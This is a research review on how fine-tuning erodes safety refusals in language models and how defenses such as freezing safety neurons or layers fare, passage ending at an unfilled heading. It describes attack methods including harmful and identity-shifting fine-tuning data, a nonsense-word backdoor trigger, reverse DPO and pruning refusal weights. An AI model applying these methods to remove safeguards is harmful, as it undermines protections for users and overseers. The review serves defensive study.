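# Testing whether safety-preserving fine-tuning methods prevent the loss of safety

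## How fine-tuning erodes safety and how a defense is tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what precedes it. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, after which it can continue almost any passage, whether a recipe for soup or for poison. They then train it further, on example dialogues and human ratings of its answers, to bring its behavior closer to what they intend. Researchers call this further training alignment and the resulting model an aligned model. An aligned model follows ordinary instructions and declines harmful ones, usually with a short apology and sometimes a reason. Researchers call such a response a refusal.

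Fine-tuning is additional training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model on discharge letters. This training changes the same weights that make the model refuse harmful requests, and the adapted model sometimes answers requests that the original declined. This effect, called safety erosion, can happen even when the new training data contain nothing harmful, so a customer may cause it without noticing. Several research groups have proposed ways to prevent it, many of which freeze or constrain the layers, neurons or directions in weight space that seem to be responsible for safe behavior. Finding out whether these methods work requires experiments, and the results depend a good deal on how the experiments are set up.

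### Full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

A fine-tuning example usually consists of a system prompt s (standing instructions to the model), a user message u, and the answer a that the model should learn to give. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal of training as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that makes the given answers most probable:

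minimize over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

θ stands for the weights of the aligned model, and the sum runs over only the customer's examples. Unless those examples include refusals, no term rewards the model for continuing to refuse, so any change in its safety is a side effect of the training.

In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small learned correction. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and, for example, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, which saves memory and computing time. The owner can keep the adapter as a separate small file or add it permanently into W. The 2023 experiments already gave little evidence that such a small correction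 would leave refusal intact.

### The finding of 2023

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI trained on customers' data through an online service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. To measure safety, they wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it does exactly what the user asked). The harmful rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

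The fine-tuning experiments used three kinds of training data. Explicitly harmful data paired harmful instructions with compliant answers, in sets of 10, 50 or 100 examples. Identity-shifting data consisted of ten handwritten dialogues with no harmful content, in which the model took on the name "Absolutely Obedient Agent", promised to follow every instruction, and answered innocent requests with a set phrase declaring its obedience. Harmless data came from public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful, namely Alpaca, Dolly and, for a version of Llama that also accepts images, LLaVA-Instruct.

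| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmful rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
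| LLaVA-Instruct, 1 pass | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety guardrails, for less than $0.20. The same attack on Llama took five gradient steps. Content filters offered little protection. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 harmful instructions and 21 of the 100 harmful answers. GPT-4, used as a judge, caught all 100, but none of the filters tested, including GPT-4, flagged the identity-shifting dialogues.

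Harmless data did less damage. The researchers had removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly to imitate a user who takes no precautions, so the figures describe datasets without most of their refusals. They also used the officially recommended settings. When they raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) from 2×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵ and cut the batch size (the number of examples used for each step) from 128 to 16, Llama's harmful rate after training on Alpaca rose from 16.1% to 46.4%. A user with no harmful intent who chooses poor settings can therefore damage Llama's safety about as much as the ten harmful examples did.

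LoRA did not prevent the loss of safety. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama's harmful rate was 80.6% with a LoRA adapter and 80.0% with full fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it was 25.2% with an adapter and 16.1% with full fine-tuning. The two methods ran with different learning rates and batch sizes, so we can't use these results to rank them, but an adapter is clearly large enough to make the model unsafe.

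Both models are now years out of date, but later studies support the finding. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two newer small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and Dolly. Compliance with unsafe requests rose substantially for every pairing of model and dataset. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that purely harmless samples can compromise models with safety training. However, not every harmless dataset has this effect. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), presents experiments in which training on SST2, a collection of sentences labeled by sentiment, hardly changed the harmful rate of a Llama-2 model.

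Why harmless data erodes safety is less settled. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its earlier safety training as it learns something new, or that the training may push it toward helpfulness at the expense of caution. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers, then fine-tuned it on those. The harmful rate was far lower than after training on the original answers. The mechanics of training alone therefore do not explain the erosion, and most of it seems to come from text that differs from what the model would have written.

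### Before, during or after fine-tuning

Surveys generally group defenses by when they act. Huang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a software toolkit for comparing defenses, all do this. The formula for fine-tuning makes the grouping easy to follow, because each group of methods changes a different part of the formula.

Defenses that act before fine-tuning change θ, the model the customer starts from. Vaccine, an early example, disturbs the model's internal representations during alignment and trains it to keep refusing even under the worst disturbance of a given size. TAR simulates some harmful training steps and adjusts the starting weights so that the model remains bad at producing harmful answers afterwards. The developer applies these defenses only once and does not need to see any customer's data.

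During fine-tuning, a defender can restrict the weight change Δθ or alter the training examples in the sum. Some methods restrict Δθ by protecting parameters. SPPFT freezes a contiguous block of layers that its developers identified as important for safety, ML-LR trains fragile modules at a lower learning rate than robust ones, and SaLoRA uses a fixed module to steer an adapter's effect away from the directions that matter for safety. Other methods leave every weight free and change the data. SafeInstr mixes in harmful requests paired with safe answers, while filters remove suspicious examples. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores each example by how far one training step on it would lower a measure of the model's safety, then drops the examples with the worst scores. A few methods do neither. PTST, for example, trains with a plain system prompt and adds a safety prompt only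 when the model is deployed.

After fine-tuning, the defender can edit the weights θ + Δθ. Safe LoRA projects the learned update onto a subspace computed from the difference between an aligned and an unaligned version of the same model, while Antidote zeroes out weights that seem to cause harmful answers. Like the methods that protect parameters during training, Safe LoRA assumes that safety is localized in the model's weights.

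Unlike filtering, constraining parameters does not require the defender to decide which examples are dangerous. Huang and colleagues therefore reason that limiting how far the weights drift should help against both harmful and harmless data, while filters should suit data with some harmful examples mixed in. They base this on how the methods work. They decline to rank the defenses on the published results because some papers tested only harmful data, others tested only harmless data, and even papers with the same kind of attack used different datasets.

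### The parts of a test

Measuring how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning requires several choices, even before a defense is tested, and each can change the result. Fraser and colleagues needed a starting model, training data, a training recipe, test requests and a judge. They trained on 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from each collection, using LoRA with batches of 64, a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ and five passes over the data, and repeated the training five times with different random seeds. They tested the models on the 440 unsafe instructions of SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark with 44 categories of risk. A language model that the benchmark's creators had trained on human labels judged the responses.

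Studies start from models with similar names but different amounts of safety training. Many use Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta aligned with a large amount of human feedback. Huang and colleagues point to a separate line of work, largely their own, in which researchers start from the unaligned Llama-2-7B and align it themselves. One such experiment used 1,000 alignment examples. Fine-tuning may erode safety differently in a model with so little safety training, and a defense that works there has not yet been shown to work on a commercial model.

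Testing a defense also requires fine-tuning the same model on the same data with the same recipe, but without the defense. The system prompts have to match too. In the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate before fine-tuning was 0%, 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5%, depending on the system prompt used with each dataset, so they compared each fine-tuned model with the original under the same prompt.

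An undefended run is easy to beat, so a new method should also be compared with a competing defense, especially the simple one of mixing safety examples into the data, which Qi and colleagues had already found to reduce the damage without undoing it. Methods that protect parameters also need a matched control, a run that restricts training by the same amount at a place with no known link to safety. Any restriction may happen to blunt a particular attack, so without this control an experimenter could credit the "safety layers" with an effect that any similar restriction would have produced. Prefix tuning, for example, trains a short learned prefix, leaves the network's own weights unchanged, and was not designed for safety. Yet in the 2023 results, Llama's harmful rate with identity-shifting data stayed at 0% under prefix tuning, compared with 72.1% under full fine-tuning. With Alpaca the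 order reversed, and the rate was 24.8% under prefix tuning and 16.1% under full fine-tuning.

The choice of test requests and judge can change a result severalfold. Qi and colleagues' Alpaca-trained Llama had a harmful rate of 16.1% on their own instructions with GPT-4 as the judge, but 5.2% on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, with a keyword search as the judge. A response that a judge marks as "fulfilled" is also not always harmful. Fraser and colleagues describe two models that received the same mark for answering a request for hate speech, though one had written something essentially harmless and the other something highly toxic. If the harmful examples in the training data, those the defender uses to build the defense, and those in the final test overlap, the defense may only have memorized those examples.

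Two further scores measure whether a defended model is still useful. The task score measures task utility, which is how well the model does the job the customer fine-tuned it for. It can be, for instance, the share of correct answers in mathematics or the overlap between the model's summaries and reference summaries. This score matters because a defense that froze every weight would preserve safety perfectly but prevent the model from learning the task. The over-refusal score counts how often the model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. The evaluation that Huang and colleagues describe as common in the field uses only the harmful rate and the task score, so a defended model could do well on both and still refuse legitimate questions. Li and colleagues define alignment drift more broadly, to include excessive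 refusal as well as excessive compliance.

### Harmful rate, refusal rate and the share of erosion prevented

The harmful rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. The refusal rate is the share that it explicitly declines. The two need not add up to 100%, because a model can also ramble, change the subject, or give an answer too vague to help anyone. If a model answers 15 of 100 harmful requests, declines 70, and responds to the other 15 in one of these ways, its harmful rate is 15% and its refusal rate is 70%. A paper that counted every response other than a refusal as unsafe would report 30%, twice the actual harmful rate.

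To compare defenses across studies with different starting points, one can ask how much of the damage each of them averted. Write H₀ for the harmful rate before fine-tuning, H₁ for the rate after plain fine-tuning, and H₂ for the rate after fine-tuning with the defense. Then

share of erosion prevented = (H₁ − H₂) / (H₁ − H₀)

Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 45% after plain fine-tuning, and 15% after fine-tuning with the defense. Plain fine-tuning added 40 percentage points and the defense prevented 30 of them, so it prevented 30/40 = 75% of the erosion. A value of 0% means the defense had no effect, a negative value means it made the erosion worse, and a value above 100% means the model ended up safer than it was before fine-tuning. This percentage does not measure the remaining risk. In this example, the defended model still answers three times as many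 harmful requests as the original.

The measure is unreliable when plain fine-tuning does little damage. Suppose the harmful rate is 5% before fine-tuning (H₀), 8% after plain fine-tuning (H₁) and 6% with the defense (H₂). The share is 2/3, or 67%, which is close to the first result, but it would be 133% if H₂ were 4% and zero if H₂ were 8%. An error of one percentage point in H₂ changes the share by 1/(H₁ − H₀), which is 2.5 points when the damage is 40 points and 33 points when the damage is 3. An error in H₁ or H₀ also changes the denominator, and if plain fine-tuning doesn't change the harmful rate, the denominator is zero and the share is undefined.

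Errors of that size are common. With 330 test requests and a true harmful rate of 8%, the random selection of requests alone gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Training adds further variation. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues observed, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes over Dolly complied with 73% or 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the random seed. On a dataset like SST2, where there is almost no erosion to prevent, a defense can therefore appear to prevent nearly any share of it, and a reader needs the three raw rates to tell whether that share is meaningful.

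### Honest customers and determined ones

Preventing a high share of erosion can show that a method protects honest customers, who want a better model for some task and would rather keep it safe, or that it stops determined ones, who want to remove the safety. Which of these it shows depends on who did the training. Huang and colleagues consider unintentional harm more common, where users collect data that contain harmful material and cannot or do not screen it. In their threat model, the customer of a hosted fine-tuning service controls the data and the provider controls the training. Someone who downloads open weights controls both and can leave the defense out.

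The relevant test for honest customers uses ordinary data and training recipes, including careless ones, and gives the task score nearly as much weight as the harmful rate. Testing against a determined customer requires an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and adjusts the fine-tuning to get around it. Because this attacker needs only one attack that works, the average result over a set of standard attacks is a poor measure of the risk. Developers sometimes limit which attacks their defense is meant to cover. Hu and colleagues, for example, assume for their filter that the provider's safety evaluation is accurate, and they exclude attacks designed to deceive it, such as harmful data in cipher or a hidden trigger.

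Qi and colleagues built a trigger of this kind in 2023. They added three nonsense words to the end of each of 100 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers, then mixed in 100 harmful instructions without those words, paired with refusals. After training on the mixture, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 4.2% of the harmful test instructions, close to its 1.8% before training. It answered 63.3% when the three words were appended.

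## Freezing safety neurons: the 2024 pruning study

Methods that protect parameters assume that refusal depends on an identifiable part of the model, and that leaving this part unchanged keeps the model safe. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang et al., 2024) tested both assumptions on Llama-2 chat models. It found a small set of weights that the models need in order to refuse, but freezing safety weights during fine-tuning did not stop the model from losing its safety.

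### Scoring weights for safety and utility

The study's method comes from pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting the weights that contribute least. A pruning score estimates how much the model's behavior on a set of examples would change if a given weight were set to zero. Wei and colleagues computed these scores separately on refusals and on ordinary answers, then looked for weights that mattered only for refusals.

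The researchers gave Llama-2-7B-chat 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench and kept its refusals. They took the ordinary answers from a cleaned version of Alpaca, after removing safety-related examples. Each calculation used a sample of 128 prompt-response pairs.

Their main score, called SNIP, starts from the same loss that fine-tuning minimizes, L(x) = −log p(response | prompt). For the weight in row i and column j of a matrix W, the score is

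I(Wᵢⱼ) = average over examples x of |Wᵢⱼ · ∂L(x)/∂Wᵢⱼ|

The derivative gives the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Multiplying it by the weight approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.02 with a derivative of 3 scores 0.06, while a weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.01 scores only 0.005, so a larger weight can be less important. The researchers also tried a score called Wanda, which multiplies the size of a weight by the strength of the inputs it receives, but SNIP worked slightly better in early experiments.

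A high safety score is not enough to make a weight specific to safety, because a refusal is also a piece of English and the model needs its general language ability to write one. In each row of each matrix, Wei and colleagues therefore took the top q% of weights by safety score and struck out any that were also in the top p% by utility score:

S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p)

With p = q = 5, a row of 4,096 weights has about 205 on each list. Removing the top utility weights from the safety list left 2.41% of the weights across Llama-2-7B-chat, so about half of the top safety weights were also top utility weights. Wei and colleagues call each remaining weight a safety-critical neuron, although "neuron" usually means a whole unit with many weights.

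### Removing the safety neurons

The researchers then set the isolated weights to zero and gave the model 100 AdvBench instructions that they had kept out of the scoring. They counted a response as harmful if a keyword search found no standard refusal phrase in it. They measured general ability as the average accuracy on six public tests of reading, common sense and school science. The intact model averaged 0.58.

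Removing the 2.41% raised the harmful rate from about zero to 92% and lowered accuracy to 0.51. A smaller removal of 0.86%, with p = 7 and q = 3, left accuracy at 0.58 and the harmful rate at 6%. But that model answered 97% of the same instructions when they ended in an adversarial suffix, a string of characters optimized to get past refusals. When Wei and colleagues skipped the subtraction and removed the weights with the highest safety scores, the model also stopped being safe, but accuracy fell to about 0.35.

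The paper slightly understates the loss of general ability from removing the isolated set when it calls the loss mild. Three of the six tests offer two answers and the other three usually offer four, so random guessing would score about 0.375. The fall from 0.58 to 0.51 therefore erased about a third of the model's margin over guessing. Some of the responses that the keyword search counted as harmful may also have been nonsense.

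Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, provide a matched control for this kind of test. They define a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix and call it a safety neuron if switching it off noticeably changes the model's internal representation of every harmful query in a set. Switching off the safety neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 0.5% of the total, raised its average harmful rate on three test sets from 4.2% to 87.2%, while switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 6.0%. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B showed a similar gap, and general ability fell by no more than three points in any model. The evidence that refusal depends on a small part of the network is fairly strong, though researchers disagree about which part. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, which tests neurons by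 patching their activations while the model is running, puts the share at about 5%.

### Freezing them during fine-tuning

Wei and colleagues froze the top q% of safety neurons in Llama-2-7B-chat, then fine-tuned the model on n examples from Alpaca. The table shows the harmful rate on the 100 AdvBench instructions.

| Share of all weights frozen | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
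| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that freezing counteracts the attack only when the model is fine-tuned on 10 examples and more than half of its weights are frozen. Assuming the model answered no harmful instructions before fine-tuning, freezing 67.27% of the weights prevented 57% of the loss of safety with 10 examples, but about 7% with 50 and 5% with 100. The last two gains could be due to chance, since the test used only 100 instructions. Freezing fewer weights had some effect with 10 examples, but the model still answered at least a third of the harmful instructions.

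The frozen sets were much larger than the 2 or 3% that the removal experiment had isolated. The percentages in the table match the top 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70% of the weights in the scored matrices, which hold about 96% of Llama-2-7B's parameters. This suggests the researchers ranked the weights by safety score alone, without subtracting the utility weights. If so, even the smallest frozen set contained the whole 2.41%, yet freezing that set did not reduce the loss of safety.

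The table has no matched control, such as freezing an equal number of random weights, so the one clear success may have nothing to do with safety neurons.

Training on harmless data also damaged safety unusually badly in this study. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples produced a harmful rate of 94%, whereas Qi and colleagues measured 5.2% on AdvBench after a full pass over Alpaca. A different training recipe could explain the difference, and the table alone doesn't show whether freezing works better when training is gentler.

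### Why a necessary part may not be a sufficient defense

The two results are compatible because the experiments test different things. Let W_S be the safety weights and W_R all the others. Removal sets W_S to zero, and the resulting model, with weights (0, W_R), complies with harmful requests, so the existing refusal mechanism depends on W_S. Freezing produces a model with weights (W_S, W_R + Δ), where Δ is whatever the training changes. Freezing protects the model only if it still refuses under every Δ that the training is likely to reach, which the removal experiment doesn't test.

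A simple network shows how the protection can fail. One unit computes h = w·x, which is large when the request x is harmful, and the network refuses whenever v·h exceeds a threshold b. Setting w to zero makes h zero, so with a positive threshold the model never refuses. If w is frozen instead and the rest of the network is trained, training can shrink v or raise b until the model answers everything, even though h still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In a deep network, training can also alter the earlier layers, so that the units with frozen weights receive different inputs and no longer activate on harmful requests.

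Wei and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that fine-tuning may create "alternative pathways" around the original safety mechanism. They take the idea from Lee and colleagues, who found that training GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, to be less toxic taught it to bypass the regions that produce toxic text but did not remove them. The freezing results fit this hypothesis, but Wei and colleagues did not test it directly, for example by tracing a new pathway inside the fine-tuned model or checking whether the frozen weights still responded to harmful requests. Alternatively, the scores may have picked out the wrong weights, in which case freezing better-chosen ones might still protect the model.

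Some later methods try to make refusal less dependent on one small set of weights. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) freezes the safety neurons and gradually prunes them, so that other neurons have to learn to refuse as well. It then restores the original neurons. *SafeNeuron* (2026) also aims for distributed and redundant safety mechanisms. Both methods act during safety alignment, before a customer fine-tunes the model.

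### The repetition on four models

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the freezing experiment in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* as a baseline for SPPFT, their own layer-freezing method. They used the selection method of Wei and colleagues and froze the same proportion of each model as SPPFT does. None of the training data contained harmful requests. The normal set had 1,000 ordinary examples. The implicit set had 4,000 examples whose answers began with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, the answer is". The backdoor set mixed 1,500 ordinary examples with 1,500 that had this opening in the answer and a trigger phrase in the instruction. Training ran for three passes. The harmful rate is the share of all 520 AdvBench instructions that the model was willing to answer.

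| Model (harmful rate before training) | Normal data, nothing frozen / neurons frozen | Implicit data, nothing frozen / neurons frozen | Backdoor data, nothing frozen / neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (5.77%) | 44.42% / 43.65% | 42.69% / 41.92% | 52.50% / 51.15% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat (1.35%) | 10.58% / 12.69% | 58.85% / 58.07% | 60.58% / 59.42% |
| gemma-2b-it (3.27%) | 18.27% / 17.69% | 54.04% / 54.81% | 48.08% / 49.04% |
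| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct (0.77%) | 40.00% / 38.46% | 87.69% / 81.35% | 80.96% / 76.73% |

For Llama-3 with normal data, the difference between 44.42% and 43.65% is four instructions out of 520, or 2% of the erosion. The largest reduction in the table, for Phi-3 with implicit data, is a little over 7% of the erosion, and in three of the twelve comparisons freezing made the harmful rate slightly worse. These results also make it less likely that the original experiment failed only because its training was so destructive, because Llama-2 lost comparatively little safety on the normal data and freezing still did not help.

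Li, Yao and colleagues had a reason to want this baseline to do badly, since their own method competes with it, but their result agrees with what Wei and colleagues reported about the neurons they had identified. Li, Yao and colleagues explain the result differently. They suggest that many of the scattered neurons deal more with meaning than with safety, and they report much better results from freezing whole layers. If that advantage holds up, it matters which weights are frozen, and the alternative pathways are not always easy to find.

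### Later methods that train the safety neurons

Two later papers report success from training the safety neurons on refusals and freezing everything else. Neither method freezes the safety neurons while a customer fine-tunes the model.

SN-Tune, the basic method of Zhao and colleagues, trains for a single pass at a very low learning rate on 50 examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered the average rate of harmful responses across direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from 65.5% to 2.0%. This shows that training a few neurons can strengthen refusal, but the test did not include any later fine-tuning.

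Zhao and colleagues tested later fine-tuning separately, with a variant called RSN-Tune. They suspected that ordinary training damages safety because it changes the "foundation neurons" that the model uses for text in general, and some of these are also safety neurons. RSN-Tune therefore strengthens only the safety neurons that are not foundation neurons. The researchers used Wikipedia text to identify the foundation neurons. They then fine-tuned the strengthened models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

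| Model | Harmful rate before any tuning | After GSM8K alone | After SN-Tune, then GSM8K | After RSN-Tune, then GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 41% | 38% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 36% | 79% | 72% | 41% |

Compared with the original models, RSN-Tune prevented 37% of the loss of safety in Llama-2 and 88% in Mistral, with almost no loss in mathematics scores. SN-Tune had brought Mistral's harmful rate on direct requests down to 0% in the first test, but fine-tuning on mathematics raised it to 72%, so a good result on that test did not show that safety would last. Strengthening the safety neurons did little to preserve safety through fine-tuning unless the researchers avoided the foundation neurons.

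RSN-Tune comes closest to answering the negative result, but the answer is partial. It was tested on only two models and one harmless dataset, without a control that strengthens an equal number of random neurons. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the freezing experiments. If safety eroded mainly because fine-tuning overwrote neurons that safety and general ability share, freezing the top safety weights should have prevented much of the erosion. However, the two groups select their neurons differently, and Zhao and colleagues did not report freezing the neurons they selected during the mathematics training.

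In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) select units in the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each position in the text separately. They record each unit's strongest response to every prompt in a set and fit a simple classifier that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. They call the units that contribute most to a "harmful" classification safety neurons. Units that respond to similar prompts form a cluster and share one learned update, so training adjusts only 0.4 million numbers on average. The training data are 20,000 examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers.

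NeST cut the average harmful rate of ten text models from 44.5% to 1.1% on 1,000 jailbreak prompts that it had not trained on. Training all the weights on the same data cut it to 1.0%. SN-Tune averaged 50.4%, worse than the untouched models. But with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge instead, SN-Tune did better than the untouched models, averaging 11.2% against their 17.0%.

Behrouzi and colleagues also applied NeST to ten versions of these models fine-tuned for jobs such as medical consultation and financial reasoning. Training the same neuron clusters on safety data cut the models' average harmful rate from 53.8% to 0.8%. The formula for the share of erosion prevented gives about 570% here, because the original models already answered 44.5% of the jailbreak prompts. NeST mostly added jailbreak resistance that the original models never had. The paper measured general ability with standard benchmarks,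 which don't show whether, for example, the medical model was still as good at medicine after the repair.

This success does not contradict Wei and colleagues, because NeST repairs a model after the customer's training has finished. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also repairs models afterwards, by transplanting safety neurons from a reference model without further training. A provider can use either method as long as the customer does not train the model again after the repair. If the customer does, the repaired neurons have the same problem as the originals, and Behrouzi and colleagues exclude attackers who can do that from their threat model. A direct test of the negative result would freeze the neurons that NeST or Zhao and colleagues identify, fine-tune the rest on a customer's data, and compare the result with a run that freezes the same number of random neurons.

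## Freezing safety layers: the SPPFT result and its 2026 re-test

SPPFT (safely partial-parameter fine-tuning), a method from Li and colleagues, freezes a block of whole layers. As a baseline, they also tried freezing scattered safety neurons, which barely helped. SPPFT prevented most of the loss of safety in the original experiments and almost none in a 2026 re-test, but the two used very different training data. A model such as Llama is a stack of layers, 32 in the versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For every position in the text, the model carries a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer takes the hidden state as input, adds to it and passes the result up, and the hidden state that leaves the top layer determines the next word.

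### How SPPFT finds the safety layers

Li and colleagues put every question into the same template, so the prompt always ends with the same colon. At that last position, the model starts with the same vector whether the question is about presidents or bank robbery. By the top layer, the vector leads to an answer for the first question and a refusal for the second, so some of the layers must introduce the difference.

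To find them, the researchers ran 100 normal and 100 malicious questions through each model, recorded the last-position vector after every layer, and compared 500 random pairs of each kind. For each layer they averaged

angle(normal question, malicious question) − angle(normal question, another normal question)

The difference is close to zero if a layer processes a malicious question as just another topic. It was close to zero in the first few layers of all four models, then grew quickly from some layer in the middle before leveling off. The layers where it grew quickly were the first estimate of the safety layers. Three of the models also had published pre-alignment versions, which showed no noticeable difference at any layer.

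The second stage adjusts the edges of the block. Multiplying a block's weights by a number slightly above 1 strengthens its influence on the output. When Li and colleagues multiplied the weights of layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2, the number of malicious questions the model did not refuse fell from 29 to 9. Scaling layers 6 to 12 also gave 9, so this count could not show where the block begins. They instead counted how many of 721 harmless questions with dangerous-sounding verbs the model refused.

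Llama-2-7b-chat refused 169 of the 721 before any scaling and 187 with layers 9 to 12 multiplied by 1.15. Extending the block upward raised the count to 227 at layer 13 and 237 at layer 14, but adding layer 15 lowered it to 218, so the researchers set the upper edge at 14. They then extended the block downward. Adding layers 8, 7 and 6 in turn raised the count to 263, 268 and 297, but adding layer 5 lowered it to 189. The model's safety layers are therefore layers 6 to 14, counting from zero. The same search gave layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 11 in gemma-2b-it, which has 18 layers, and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct.

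This procedure finds the block of layers that, when amplified, makes a model most likely to refuse requests. It doesn't test whether training other layers could get around that block. Li and colleagues also mention a concurrent pruning-based method that identifies entirely different safety layers in Llama-2.

### Harmful rates with the safety layers frozen

Li and colleagues tested SPPFT on the same normal, implicit and backdoor data used for the neuron baseline, none of which contained harmful requests. Each cell below gives the harmful rate after full fine-tuning, the rate after SPPFT, and the share of the safety loss that SPPFT prevented.

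| Model (harmful rate before training) | Normal data | Implicit data | Backdoor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (5.77%) | 44.42% / 9.62% (90%) | 42.69% / 6.15% (99%) | 52.50% / 8.27% (95%) |
| Llama-2-7b-chat (1.35%) | 10.58% / 2.88% (83%) | 58.85% / 6.73% (91%) | 60.58% / 5.58% (93%) |
| gemma-2b-it (3.27%) | 18.27% / 5.58% (85%) | 54.04% / 6.35% (94%) | 48.08% / 5.19% (96%) |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct (0.77%) | 40.00% / 7.12% (84%) | 87.69% / 3.27% (97%) | 80.96% / 9.04% (90%) |

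For Llama-3 with normal data, SPPFT prevented (44.42 − 9.62) / (44.42 − 5.77) = 34.80 / 38.65, or 90%, of the rise in the harmful rate. Across the table, this share ranges from 83% to 99%, whereas freezing neurons never prevented much more than 7%. Some safety was still lost, as Phi-3 answered 4 of the 520 harmful test questions before training and 37 after SPPFT on normal data. Li and colleagues give a single figure for each combination, so the variation between training runs is unknown, but the gains are much too large to come from the choice of test questions. Backdoor data built from a different dataset gave a similar result, with an average rise in the harmful rate of 3.74 points.

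To test whether it matters which layers SPPFT freezes, Li and colleagues froze either all the layers below the safety layers or all those above them, and trained the rest.

| Model | Normal data, lower layers frozen / upper layers frozen | Implicit data, lower layers frozen / upper layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 59.42% / 37.31% | 65.77% / 33.65% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 33.65% / 13.65% | 70.96% / 50.58% |
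| gemma-2b-it | 19.42% / 19.81% | 57.88% / 44.42% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 34.04% / 35.12% | 65.58% / 58.65% |

The best of these runs, Phi-3 fine-tuned on implicit data with its upper layers frozen, prevented a third of the safety loss. Several runs reduced safety more than full fine-tuning did. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on normal data, freezing the first six layers raised the harmful rate from 10.58% to 33.65%.

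Most of these comparisons aren't matched controls, because the frozen blocks differ in size. Llama-3 has 7 safety layers, with 6 layers below them and 19 above. Freezing the 19 upper layers restricts training far more than freezing the 7 safety layers, but it protected much less. In gemma, the three blocks have six layers each, so the comparison is matched. After fine-tuning on normal data, the harmful rate was 5.58% with the safety layers frozen and more than 19% with either of the other blocks frozen. This is good evidence that the position of the frozen layers matters when the training data contains no harmful requests.

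The researchers also mixed malicious examples into ordinary ones, and SPPFT protected less as the malicious share rose. In a separate test, they used reverse DPO, which trains a model to prefer a harmful answer over a safe one. Reverse DPO alone produced harmful rates between 26.5% and 41.6%. Freezing the safety layers lowered the rates to between 10.8% and 16.4%, still well above where the models started.

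Li and colleagues intended the method for people who download a model and want to keep it safe, and for companies with a fine-tuning service, which could freeze the safety layers for every customer. In the second case, Li and colleagues assumed that a content filter would remove openly malicious examples and that the customer would not know where the safety layers were.

### Locating the damage by patching

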